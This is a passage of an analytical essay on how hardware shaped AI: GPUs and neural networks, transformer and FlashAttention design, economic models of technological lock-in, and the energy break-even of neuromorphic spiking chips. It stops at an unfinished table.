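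The speed-up was greatest for a fully connected layer with 45 million parameters. A dual-core CPU took almost 35 hours to process a million examples, and the GPU took 29 minutes. For a layer with about 0.6 million parameters, the speed-up was only 13-fold. Raina and colleagues could train a four-layer network with 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks. The published networks they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters.

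In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, Krizhevsky (2009) reported that his convolutions ran 125 to 150 times faster on a GPU. But the method he had sped up was still less accurate than the best alternative he had tried, recognizing about 58% of test images compared with about 65%.

That changed within a year on the standard test of handwritten digits. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used ordinary back-propagation, an algorithm from the 1970s and 1980s. They made the network larger than usual and slightly distorted the training images before every pass, so the same image rarely appeared twice. The best network misread 35 of 10,000 digits, compared with 39 for the previous record, set with a more complicated method. Training took 114.5 hours on one gaming card. The main routines ran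 40 times faster than on a CPU, so the same experiment without a GPU would have taken about half a year. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

In 2011 the group extended this work to convolutional networks in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues. They set records on two object recognition tests and could train large networks in days instead of months. Simply moving from one Nvidia card to its successor made their program two to three times faster. The new card had a cache for its main memory, so they had to plan less of the data movement by hand.

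In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton then applied the approach to a much harder problem. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million examples. The ImageNet contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. A version of AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

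Training took five to six days on two gaming cards. If a CPU had been 35 times slower, as Nvidia's measurements suggest, one training run would have taken six or seven months. Hardly anyone could have developed the network on a CPU, because researchers learn which designs work by training many of them. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could improve their results just by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

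Without these researchers, Nvidia would probably have taken longer to discover its most important market, but no single group was essential. Teams in Seoul, Redmond, Stanford, Toronto, Lugano and Bonn all had the same idea. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) reports that the Bonn team made training about 100 times faster. When so many people make the same discovery within a few years, the conditions they share probably explain much of it. These teams all had access to cheap GPUs and knew that neural networks consisted largely of matrix products.

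### A few GPUs against 16,000 CPU cores

In 2012, researchers could get more computation from CPUs as well as GPUs. Google had an enormous number of CPUs, and in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) used 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines for three days to train a network with a billion connections. They trained it on unlabelled images from the internet to see whether it would learn to recognize faces.

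In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated some of this work on three servers with four gaming GPUs each. Their network had 1.8 billion parameters, and its best face-detecting neuron told faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing. They estimated that a network with a billion parameters would take a couple of days to train.

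Connecting the GPUs was difficult because a single GPU could process an image in milliseconds, but sending a gigabyte of parameters to another machine over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues used InfiniBand, a much faster type of network used in supercomputing, and gave each GPU one region of the image. Most neurons took input from only a small patch, so the GPUs had to exchange little more than the data along the borders between regions.

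Their GPU program also ran badly at first, at 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. Each neuron had its own patch and its own weights, so the work consisted of many small, irregular calculations. They changed the network so that blocks of neurons shared a patch. The calculation for each block then became an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the main routines reached 700 to 885 billion operations per second.

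More computation did not always produce a better network. Coates and colleagues used 16 servers to train a network with 11 billion parameters, but its best cat detector was 69% accurate, compared with 73% for the smaller network. The experiment still opened this kind of research to university groups that could not have borrowed 1,000 machines from Google.

It also influenced Nvidia. Coates and colleagues suggested that someone could package routines like theirs into a library for other researchers. One of those colleagues, Bryan Catanzaro, worked at Nvidia and co-wrote the paper that introduced its cuDNN library the following year. Users kept competing with that library. At the end of 2014, Vasilache, Johnson and colleagues released convolution programs from Facebook that they had found to be faster than Nvidia's (*Fast Convolutional Nets with fbfft*, 2014).

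### Fitting models to chips

Researchers commonly redesigned their networks to suit the GPU, as Coates and colleagues did. The filter in Krizhevsky's 2009 network fitted in 33 by 33 positions, but the network produced grids of 32 by 32 outputs because GPUs work more efficiently with multiples of 32. AlexNet was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, so its designers split the neurons evenly between two GPUs and let the halves communicate only at certain layers.

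The transformer is the most important example. Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they read a text one word at a time and used the result of each step in the next. A text of 1,000 words therefore took 1,000 steps in sequence, however many multipliers the chip had. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, gave this sequential processing as a main reason for abandoning recurrence. In training, a transformer processes all the words in a text at once. It compares each word with every other word, which can take more arithmetic for long texts, but the comparisons form large matrix products.

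Vaswani and colleagues also chose between two ways of making these comparisons that took about the same amount of arithmetic in theory. They chose the one based on matrix multiplication because optimized programs for it already existed. The transformer therefore suits parallel chips partly because its inventors intended it to. Their larger model took three and a half days to train on eight Nvidia GPUs.

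FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, adapts the calculation more closely to the chip without changing its result. For each word, a transformer calculates scores *s*<sub>j</sub> that measure the relevance of the other words, and uses them to average the information *v*<sub>j</sub> stored for those words:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The usual program wrote every score to external memory and read it back for the next step. A 10,000-word text has 100 million scores for each attention head. But the numerator and denominator are both sums, so the chip can process a block of words, add its contribution to two running totals, and discard the scores. It rescales the totals as it goes to keep the exponentials from becoming too large. During training, FlashAttention recalculates the scores when it needs them, because this is faster than reading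 them from external memory.

In a test by Dao and colleagues on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the usual program but moved about a ninth as much data, and it finished almost six times faster. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) cites it as a technique driven by how GPUs and TPUs access memory. It also made long texts faster to process without a new chip.

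### Fitting chips to models

Research also influences chip design, which is easiest to see in number formats. Steinkraus and colleagues found in 2005 that imprecise numbers spoiled training. In 2017, *Mixed Precision Training*, a paper by researchers from Baidu and Nvidia, showed how to avoid most of this problem. In their method, the chip multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight so that small adjustments aren't lost. This made fast, low-precision matrix units useful for training as well as inference, and Nvidia introduced such units the same year. Yazdanbakhsh similarly says the TPU's 16-bit format evolved together with machine learning software.

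The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually specific requests in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which describes training a large model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. Most of the model's layers each contain 256 specialized subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to eight of them. To adapt the model to the slower links, DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers but sent each token to at most four servers, which reduced traffic on the slowest connections.

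They then listed what they wanted chip makers to change:

- The H800 discarded some digits when it added up products of 8-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's program had to keep moving partial sums out of the matrix units. DeepSeek asked for more precise addition.
- DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, which made 8-bit training accurate enough. It asked for matrix units that could apply these factors themselves.
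- Up to 20 of the GPU's 132 cores were busy handling communication instead of calculating. DeepSeek asked for separate hardware to do this, and for one network in place of the different ones within and between servers.

It is hard to tell how much difference such a list makes. In March 2024, more than a year before DeepSeek's paper, Nvidia announced that its Blackwell chips would support scaling factors on blocks of numbers. That feature followed a 2023 industry standard that Nvidia, AMD and other chip companies wrote with Microsoft and Meta. DeepSeek may have had more influence in China. In August 2025 it said it had chosen a number format for its V3.1 model to suit forthcoming Chinese chips.

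### Most researchers have no say

Critics of this view can point out that researchers discovered a use for the GPU but could choose only among products already on sale. Nobody at ATI or Nvidia designed a card for Oh and Jung. Steinkraus and colleagues could not find out how the cards' caches worked, because both manufacturers kept this information secret. They had to guess, and their programs ran far below the advertised speeds.

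Most academics are in a similar position today. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) studied how language researchers coped after 2005, when Google began training translation systems on far more data than universities could handle. University groups caught up by 2013, mainly because a more efficient program called KenLM let them train large models on modest hardware. Saphra and colleagues advise today's researchers to follow the hardware and to explore methods that might work well on future machines. This is sensible advice for people who can't change the hardware.

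Scientists in other fields have even lost influence. Simulations of physics and chemistry often need 64-bit numbers, and the people who ran them were among the first customers for Nvidia's computing cards. AI companies now buy most of the chips, and Yazdanbakhsh observes that chip companies put AI first, even when that hurts traditional scientific computing. For example, Nvidia's B300, which went on sale in 2025, is much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than the B200 before it.

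The best reply to this objection is that a few AI developers can now influence how chips are designed. Google employs both chip designers and model developers. Anthropic said in November 2024 that it was working with Amazon's Annapurna Labs on future Trainium chips, and that its engineers were writing low-level programs for the current ones. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans for 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI would design and Broadcom would help to develop. They scheduled the first installations for the second half of 2026 and the last for the end of 2029. Jensen Huang estimates that a data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. At that rate the whole plan would cost $500 billion to $600 billion, though using OpenAI's own chips should reduce that.

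Researchers in another science had already designed their own chips. David Shaw, who had made a fortune from a hedge fund, ran a private laboratory that designed the chips for Anton, a supercomputer built in 2008 to simulate the motion of molecules. According to Yazdanbakhsh, Anton was about 500 times faster than ordinary hardware. Researchers with enough money can decide what a chip looks like, and Shaw's laboratory did not need to sell any.

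### Who counts as a researcher?

The view is plausible only if "researcher" means different people at different times. Until about 2012 it included anyone who could afford a gaming card and was willing to write difficult software. They had no influence over the next chip, but they showed that neural networks were worth running on GPUs. They also gave away their programs. Krizhevsky and colleagues, for instance, published the code behind AlexNet, so other groups could start from a working GPU program.

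Today the researchers who influence chip design mostly work for a handful of companies that buy or build chips on a huge scale. They know which calculations their next models will need, often before this is public, so chip companies have good reason to listen to them. But most of their influence comes from their employers' money. A professor with a better idea for a chip can publish it, as DeepSeek published its list, but can't order a million chips. Many of the people who turn such ideas into hardware are chip engineers rather than AI researchers. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, previously helped develop Google's TPUs.

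Researchers therefore have the strongest claim to have decided what GPUs would be used for, but a much weaker one to have decided which chips exist. Their early choices also had the unplanned effect of steering later researchers toward Nvidia. A student who wanted to build on AlexNet in 2013 could download its code for free, but the code was written in CUDA, so it needed an Nvidia card.

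## The view that accident and lock-in decide

That student needed an Nvidia card because of how Krizhevsky had written his code, and Krizhevsky could afford his own cards because of gamers. According to the view that accident and lock-in decide, much of AI's hardware has a similar history. A chip designed for something else happened to suit neural networks and got an early lead. Each new user then gave the next user more reason to buy the same chip.

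This view holds that research ideas win because they suit the chips people already have, and that chips win because they are already ahead. Either claim could be true without the other.

### Neural networks without suitable hardware

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, makes the best-known case that hardware decides which ideas win. She begins by pointing out that the main ingredients of AlexNet existed more than twenty years before it won the ImageNet contest. Researchers had published versions of back-propagation in 1963, 1976 and 1988, and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989.

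Her explanation is that an idea succeeds only if several things go right at once. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but had trouble making its parts precisely enough, and others had to rediscover its main principles a century later. Neural networks lacked a cheap parallel processor. Researchers had argued for one since the early 1980s, but CPUs became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so chip companies had little reason to try anything riskier.

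Cireşan and colleagues' 2010 digit-recognition network would have taken about half a year to train on a CPU of the time. If CPUs improved at a steady rate, a 1990 CPU was about a hundred times slower and would have needed roughly 50 years.

The narrow channel between a CPU and its memory, which Hooker blames, only partly explains why training was slow on the CPUs of the period. It slowed down programs that trained on one example at a time, but multiplying two large matrices puts unusually little load on memory. Those CPUs also had too few arithmetic units.

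The ideas of the 1980s and 1990s needed large datasets as well as powerful computers, according to The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*. AlexNet's training photographs, for example, came from ImageNet, which dates only from 2009.

### The parallel machines of the 1980s and 1990s

Engineers did build parallel computers during the long wait. The best known was the Connection Machine of 1985, which had up to 65,536 simple processors. The Japanese government's fifth-generation project set out to build parallel computers for logical reasoning. Hooker writes that most of these machines favoured programs in Lisp and Prolog, the languages of symbolic AI. Symbolic AI tries to capture intelligence in handwritten facts and logical rules, so it needs little matrix multiplication. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to master at least one of the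 two languages, and both were awkward for programming neural networks.

Some designers did have neural networks in mind. Hooker mentions an analog chip from 1991 and a later design called HipNet-1, which she calls promising but short-lived, because every improvement required new custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after losing its funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

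Her division of the machines isn't entirely accurate. She lists the Ring Array Processor of 1989 among those that favoured symbolic AI, but a group in Berkeley designed it for neural networks that recognized speech. Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg trained a neural network on the Connection Machine in 1987. CNAPS and SPERT-II, described earlier, were also good at this work. So suitable machines existed, and the lack of a mass market explains their failure better than a mismatch with neural networks does. This part supports the markets view at least as much as the accident view.

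Hooker calls the arrival of the GPU a "fluke" and compares it to Thomas Edison's phonograph. Edison expected people to use the phonograph to preserve the last words of the dying and to teach spelling, and he was disappointed that they played popular music on it. Hooker writes that neural networks were an "entirely unimagined use" for GPUs.

Luck played a part, since people didn't buy gaming hardware to help AI research. But the match between games and neural networks is less surprising than it sounds, because graphics programs also multiply matrices, for example to rotate a scene. Any mass market for cheap parallel arithmetic would have attracted people with other uses for it. The accident was that millions of people wanted to play games with realistic graphics. Once they did, somebody was very likely to try running neural networks on graphics cards.

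### Capsule networks

Hooker thinks the lottery has become harsher as chips have become more specialized. Designing a chip takes two to three years and is profitable only if customers will still want the same calculations more than three years later. Designers therefore optimize for models that already make money. A researcher with an unusual idea then has to compete against methods that run on hardware designed for those methods.

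Her test case is the capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in its modern form in 2017. A capsule is a small group of neurons that together describe one part of an object, including its position and angle. Each capsule predicts which larger object its part belongs to, and the network gives more weight to predictions that agree. If several capsules detect an eye, a nose and a mouth that imply the same position for a face, the network detects a face. Capsule networks were meant to recognize objects from unfamiliar angles, which ordinary convolutional networks do badly.

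Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, describe what happened when they tried to make capsule networks run fast. The basic operations ran reasonably well on a CPU. On GPUs and TPUs, frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch depend on a limited set of kernels that experts have tuned by hand, and the capsule operation wasn't one of them. That left two options:

- They could build the operation out of kernels that the framework already had. This was the easiest method and ran fastest within TensorFlow and PyTorch, but it copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than necessary.
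- They could use a compiler that searches automatically for a fast program. One such compiler took about 17 minutes to find a program that beat a hand-written CUDA version. But a complete network contains many operations, and a researcher may change them several times a day. The compilers were also unreliable. Even for an ordinary convolution, an hour's search produced a program eight times slower than it should have been.

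Barham and Isard found the same kind of lock-in with programming languages. Programmers would make fewer mistakes if they could refer to the dimensions of their data by name ("height", "colour") instead of by number. But named dimensions are hard to add to a language because the kernels require data in a fixed order, and kernel writers have no reason to support them because no popular language uses them.

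The experiment shows that an unusual idea can be much harder to test than a conventional one, but not that this idea was good. Other researchers later wrote faster GPU programs for capsule networks, and the networks still worked well only on small, simple images. In 2023 Matthias Mitterreiter and colleagues gave a reason unrelated to hardware. They found that many capsules stopped learning during training because the signals that should have adjusted them faded, and that the networks didn't assemble parts into wholes as their designers had intended.

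Capsules may therefore have lost on merit, though a more convenient chip might have let researchers find the flaw sooner or fix it. The transformer, which did displace convolutional networks from much of computer vision, was just as much of a departure, but it consisted mostly of large matrix products.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

The argument so far takes the chips as given. People usually cite the economist Brian Arthur to explain how one chip could stay dominant without being the best. His paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) studies technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more people use them.

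Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The technology a user prefers is worth 12 points to that user, and the other is worth 10. Every earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value, perhaps because it has more software and more people who can help. If *n*<sub>A</sub> people already use A and *n*<sub>B</sub> use B, someone who prefers B will still choose A when

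$$10 + 0.1\,n_A > 12 + 0.1\,n_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n_A - n_B > 20.$$

With 45 users of A and 24 of B, for example, a person who prefers B gets 14.5 points from A and 14.4 from B. This person picks A, which increases A's lead, so everyone who comes later also picks A, even those who prefer B.

Until one side leads by 21, everyone follows their own preference, so the lead moves up or down by one at random. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation, treats this as the gambler's ruin problem from probability theory. If A currently leads by *x* users, then

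$$\text{probability that A wins} = \frac{x + 21}{42}.$$

A and B start with equal chances. If A happens to get ten users ahead, its chance of taking the whole market rises to 74%, although A itself is no better than before. On average, the contest is over after 21 × 21 = 441 users. If each earlier user added a full point instead of 0.1, a lead of three would settle it, after nine users on average.

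Small subsidies have no effect after that. When A leads by 100 users, even someone who prefers B gets 8 points more from A. A subsidy worth 5 points would persuade nobody to choose B, while one worth 13 would persuade everyone.

The model shows how chance can determine a lasting winner, but it depends on strong assumptions, which Arthur (1983) lists in an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. It assumes that nobody owns the technologies or can set their price, that users can't wait to see what others do, and that each additional user keeps adding to a technology's benefits. If the benefits level off, the two technologies can share the market.

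The assumption about ownership most clearly fails for AI chips. Nvidia owned CUDA and paid for its development for years before many people wanted it, so its lead did not come mainly from the order in which users arrived. The other assumptions matter too. Google ran a few programs on an enormous scale, so it gained less than a small laboratory from other people's CUDA software and more from a chip designed for its own needs. In the example, a buyer who preferred B by 50 points instead of 2 would keep choosing it until A led by more than 500 users. The AI chip market roughly followed this pattern, with the biggest buyers building alternatives and most of the smaller ones staying with Nvidia.

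### A naval reactor in civilian power stations

Nuclear power is a real case in which demand from one market determined the technology used in another. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan notes that experts considered light water inferior to other designs, and he attributes its dominance largely to its early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy.

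The US Navy wanted compact reactors for submarines and other ships. When the government then wanted a civilian nuclear power station, the fastest way to get one was to adapt a naval design, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, and his team started from the reactor for the aircraft carrier *Enterprise*. Their plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was running less than four years after construction began. Other designs then had to compete with one that engineers already knew how to build.

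As with gaming, customers with no interest in the later use paid for the early development, and later users adopted what was ready. But compactness matters much more in a submarine than in a power station, whereas gamers and AI researchers both wanted a lot of cheap parallel arithmetic. The navy's preferences could therefore more easily have led civilian users to a worse design than gamers' preferences could have led AI researchers to one.

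AI developers also get more chances to correct a mistake. A reactor runs for decades, while data centres replace their chips every few years, and Nvidia has redesigned its GPUs for AI several times. The lock-in was incomplete even in nuclear power, since Canada developed heavy-water reactors and still runs them.

### Liebowitz and Margolis's reply

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are sceptical of such stories and argue that a lasting early lead is not necessarily a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they examine a popular example, the claim that Sony's Betamax format for home video recorders was better than VHS and lost because VHS got ahead by luck.

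In fact Betamax had the early lead. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS recorders went on sale there in the summer of 1977. Buyers switched to VHS because they wanted to record whole films and football games, and its larger cassette held enough tape for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, by mid-1979 it was selling more than twice as many, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

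Liebowitz and Margolis also reply directly to one of Arthur's examples, in which the first user gets 10 points from A and only 4 from B. B improves faster, and the two are equal after 30 users. If each user looks only at the present, everyone chooses A, and B never gets started. But this outcome leaves a profit for anyone who owns B.

Suppose A's value rises by 0.1 points with each user and B's by 0.3. The owner of B could pay the first 20 users to make up the difference, at a total cost of 63 points, and later users would choose B without being paid. Over 100 users, B would provide 390 points more than A, and the owner could keep part of the gain. Nvidia did something similar with CUDA.

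Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the general term for outcomes that depend on earlier events.

| Degree | What it means | What it would mean for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early events decided the outcome, but the outcome is as good as any other | Nvidia's GPUs beat AMD's, and either would have served AI equally well |
| Second | Another choice would have been better, but nobody could have known that at the time | Later research shows that AI should have used a different kind of chip |
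| Third | People knew of a better choice that was worth its cost, and still did not make it | Buyers stay with GPUs although they know of a chip worth switching to |

In their view, only the third degree is a market failure. Switching costs count too, so if a new chip is 20% better but moving to it costs more than that gain is worth, keeping the old chip is the right decision.

Nvidia's lead over AMD could be an example of the first degree. A high price for Nvidia's chips doesn't by itself make the outcome inefficient in this sense, because it mainly moves money from buyers to Nvidia. The companies and investors that gave up on neural-network hardware in the 1990s fit the second degree better. In hindsight they made an expensive mistake, but neural networks performed poorly at the time and nobody could have predicted ImageNet. Intel's cancellation of Larrabee in 2009 also fits the second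 degree better, for similar reasons.

Clear examples of the third degree are hard to find. Google built its first TPU as soon as it had a strong reason to, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. The best candidate is software, where many small users might have been better off moving together to an open standard such as OpenCL, but no single owner stood to gain enough to pay early users to switch. Whether the move would have been worthwhile depends on how much it costs to rewrite programs for another chip.

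But their reply covers only better options that somebody already knew about, while the worry about chips is that nobody will ever learn how good the alternatives could be. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss this in a footnote about electric cars, which might be better today if companies had been improving batteries since 1900. They call such cases "hypothetical path dependence" and point out that nobody can prove or disprove them.

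Liebowitz and Margolis accept, however, that markets can experiment too little. They cite another paper by Cowan, from 1991, in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is. Everyone benefits from that knowledge, but the person who tries the unfamiliar technology bears the cost. In Cowan's model, a central planner would run more trials than individual buyers do, and Liebowitz and Margolis class the resulting lock-in as third-degree. This is probably the strongest economic argument for publicly funded research on unusual chips, and it doesn't require anyone to show that a particular chip is better.

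### A lottery or a deserved win?

In their SIGARCH post, which sets out both sides of the dispute, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe how researchers routinely convert a problem into a series of matrix products so that they can use decades of existing work on compilers and chips. Nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be handled this way. A different kind of hardware also goes unused because software doesn't support it, and no one writes that software because no one uses the hardware.

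The opposing argument, for pooling effort on one platform, draws on Sutton's bitter lesson. A shared platform can make competition between ideas fairer, because researchers can compare two methods on the same chip with equally good software. But this helps only methods that the platform runs well.

Each side expects different results from scaling, the practice of improving models by using more parameters, data and computation. In 2020, Hooker thought the gains were running out. One of her examples was an image-recognition network whose successor had almost twice as many parameters but was only about one percentage point more accurate. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also cite a finding that doubling the computation reduces a language model's prediction error by only about 5%. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much computation, would cut the error by about 40%.

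These numbers made scaling look worse than it was. AI developers have since produced far more capable models by scaling up and refining the same general kind of network, and modest reductions in prediction error have accompanied large gains in capability. That is good evidence that concentrating effort on matrix hardware was worthwhile. But we can't tell from this whether another approach would have done better with the same money, because no other approach has received nearly as much.

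Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg would rather make today's accelerators more programmable than bet on a completely new design. They cite the GPU as a precedent, since it became useful for science because Nvidia made a specialized chip more general. They also mention YouTube's video chip, whose designers hardwired only the calculations that take a lot of computation and rarely change.

They also point to unusual designs that researchers have managed to test. Fast Feedforward Networks replace a large matrix product with a decision tree, so that each input uses only a small part of the network. An accelerator called Stella Nera replaces multiplication with additions and values looked up in a table. Researchers can evidently still try ideas that don't suit the GPU, but they can't easily try them at the scale of the largest language models, where it first becomes clear how well many methods work.

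### What the lottery explains

There is strong evidence that ideas sometimes win because they suit the available hardware and software. Steinkraus and colleagues chose their methods partly for this reason, and so did the inventors of the transformer.

The term "hardware lottery" implies that a losing idea was just as good, which is much harder to show. Someone would have to develop the losing idea with comparable money, talent and hardware, and Hooker herself says it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. It also isn't obvious what "better" means when, for example, a method needs half as many operations as its rival but runs at a tenth of the speed on every available chip.

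Ownership, the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis emphasize, works less well for research ideas than for chips. Nvidia had a reason to support CUDA early because it could profit if CUDA later succeeded. The researchers who developed back-propagation published it, so a company that built a chip for it could not have recovered the cost by charging everyone who later trained a neural network. Good ideas can therefore lack suitable hardware for a long time even when companies behave sensibly.

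The argument is weaker as an explanation of which chips win. Symbolic AI had its own languages and computers and a large Japanese government programme, and it still lost to neural networks. CPUs had a far bigger lead in 2009 than Nvidia has now, since nearly every computer had one and nearly all software ran on them. AI researchers still switched to GPUs because the gain in speed was so large.

Lock-in can therefore protect a dominant chip against a somewhat better rival, but probably not against one that is tens of times better at work people already want to do. It protects more strongly against a chip whose advantage appears only after researchers invent new algorithms for it, because buyers can't measure that advantage until then.

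## Do neuromorphic chips lose on merit or for lack of support?

Neuromorphic chips are the best-known example of a design that may be better but is kept out by lock-in. They need different algorithms from those AI developers use, and they have very few commercial users. Seol (2026) blames the hardware lottery for their neglect in *The Giant Hippocampus*. But engineers have been building brain-like chips since the 1980s, and enough comparisons with ordinary hardware now exist to check whether the promised savings are real.

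### How a spiking neuron works

An ordinary artificial neuron produces a number every time the network runs. A spiking neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, called its membrane potential, and sends a pulse only when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a spiking neuron has a threshold of 10 and two inputs, A with a weight of 6 and B with a weight of 5.

| Time step | Spikes arriving | Potential | Output | Potential carried forward |
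|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | none | 6 |
| 2 | none | 6 | none | 6 |
| 3 | B | 6 + 5 = 11 | spike | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| 4 | A | 1 + 6 = 7 | none | 7 |

The neuron only adds, because a spike is either present or absent. It also used its weights only three times, while a chip that processed both inputs at every step would have used them eight times. Many designs let the potential leak away slowly, so old inputs count for less.

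Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 cores, each with its own memory and up to 8,192 neurons (Pierro, Abreu and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity*). When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message across the chip. The receiving core looks up the weights of the relevant connections and adds them to its neurons' potentials. If no message arrives, the core doesn't read those weights.

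The savings therefore depend on neurons firing rarely. *ShiftLIF* (2026) models the energy of a spiking layer as the number of time steps, times the spike rate, times the energy needed to move a spike, read a weight and add it, so twice as many spikes use twice as much energy. *SpikeQ* (2026) adds the energy for updating every neuron's potential at every step, which the chip uses even if nothing fires. Idle circuits also use energy because they leak current.

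### The break-even number of spikes

An ordinary network does one multiplication per connection each time it runs. Call the energy for this *E*, including the energy to fetch the data, and suppose one spike uses *k* times as much. If the spiking network runs for *T* time steps and a fraction *r* of inputs fire in each, a connection carries *Tr* spikes on average. Spiking saves energy only if

$$Tr \times kE < E, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad Tr < \frac{1}{k}.$$

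With *k* = 4 and five time steps, a connection can carry at most 0.25 spikes in total, so fewer than 5% of the inputs may fire in each step.

*k* could be more than 1, even though adding is easier than multiplying, because the addition is a tiny part of the total energy. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) puts an addition at about 0.05 picojoules. Sending a one-bit spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 picojoules, a figure from the first Loihi chip, while moving one bit in a steady stream takes 0.25. The spike takes more energy because it travels as a separate message with its own address.

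Yan and colleagues also used a stricter comparison than most earlier studies. A neuron that can fire up to seven times can represent eight values (0 to 7), which an ordinary network can store in 3 bits. They therefore compared each spiking network with a low-precision ordinary network of the same structure, in which 80% of the values were zero and could be skipped. The spiking network broke even at a spike rate of about 30% with one time step, 8% with three and 5.7% with five, or roughly 0.25 to 0.3 spikes per connection in each case. Published spiking networks for image recognition typically use about four steps at a rate of 10%, or 0.4 spikes per connection, while some of the more accurate ones use around 32 steps at 20%, or 6.4 spikes.

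They then trained pairs of networks to sort small photographs into ten categories (the CIFAR-10 test) and put the measured spike rates into their energy model.

| Time steps | Accuracy, spiking | Accuracy, ordinary | Spike rate | Energy, spiking ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 90.7% | 90.9% | 6.4% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 92.2% | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 |

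The spiking network saved energy only at the setting where both networks performed poorly, and the saving was just 1%. These figures are calculations, not measurements on a chip, and they depend on how the network is laid out. Spiking networks benefit from short distances between cores and from keeping weights nearby from one step to the next.

Other re-examinations also identify memory access as the main problem. *STEP* (2025) found that a spiking transformer used slightly less energy for arithmetic than an ordinary low-precision one, but more once memory access was included. In *All in one timestep* (2025), memory access used about a thousand times as much energy as adding up the spikes. The paper proposes letting each spike carry one of several values, which made the network two to three times more efficient. Loihi 2 already allows this. But a network that sends a few multi-bit numbers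 in a single step is very close to an ordinary low-precision network that skips its zeros.

The break-even point also depends on how fully the ordinary chip is used. At its rated speed, an H100 spends about 1.4 picojoules on each multiplication and addition. Intel gave 23.6 picojoules as the minimum for one spike at one connection on the first Loihi, so *k* is about 17 and a connection can carry only 0.06 spikes before Loihi uses more energy. (Loihi used an older manufacturing process, which accounts for some of the gap.) But an H100 generating text for a single user reaches only a three-hundredth of its rated speed. Each multiplication and addition could then use as much as 420 picojoules, and a connection could carry 18 spikes before Loihi used more energy.

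Whether inputs are processed in batches explains much of the disagreement about neuromorphic chips. These chips do well when inputs arrive one at a time and an ordinary chip can't reuse the weights it has fetched. *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025) warns that conventional hardware uses very different amounts of energy with and without batches. Most of the large gains that neuromorphic researchers report are for single inputs.

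### From Mead's circuits to NorthPole

The word "neuromorphic" comes from Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology. In the 1980s he and his students built analog circuits that imitated parts of the nervous system, such as the retina. In 1990 he estimated that the best digital technology he could imagine would use around 1,000 picojoules per operation, about ten million times as much as the brain. Digital chips now use far less than that, although the H100's operations are simpler than the ones Mead had in mind.

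Later chips were mostly digital. The table gives a prominent result for each.

| System | Size | Task | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
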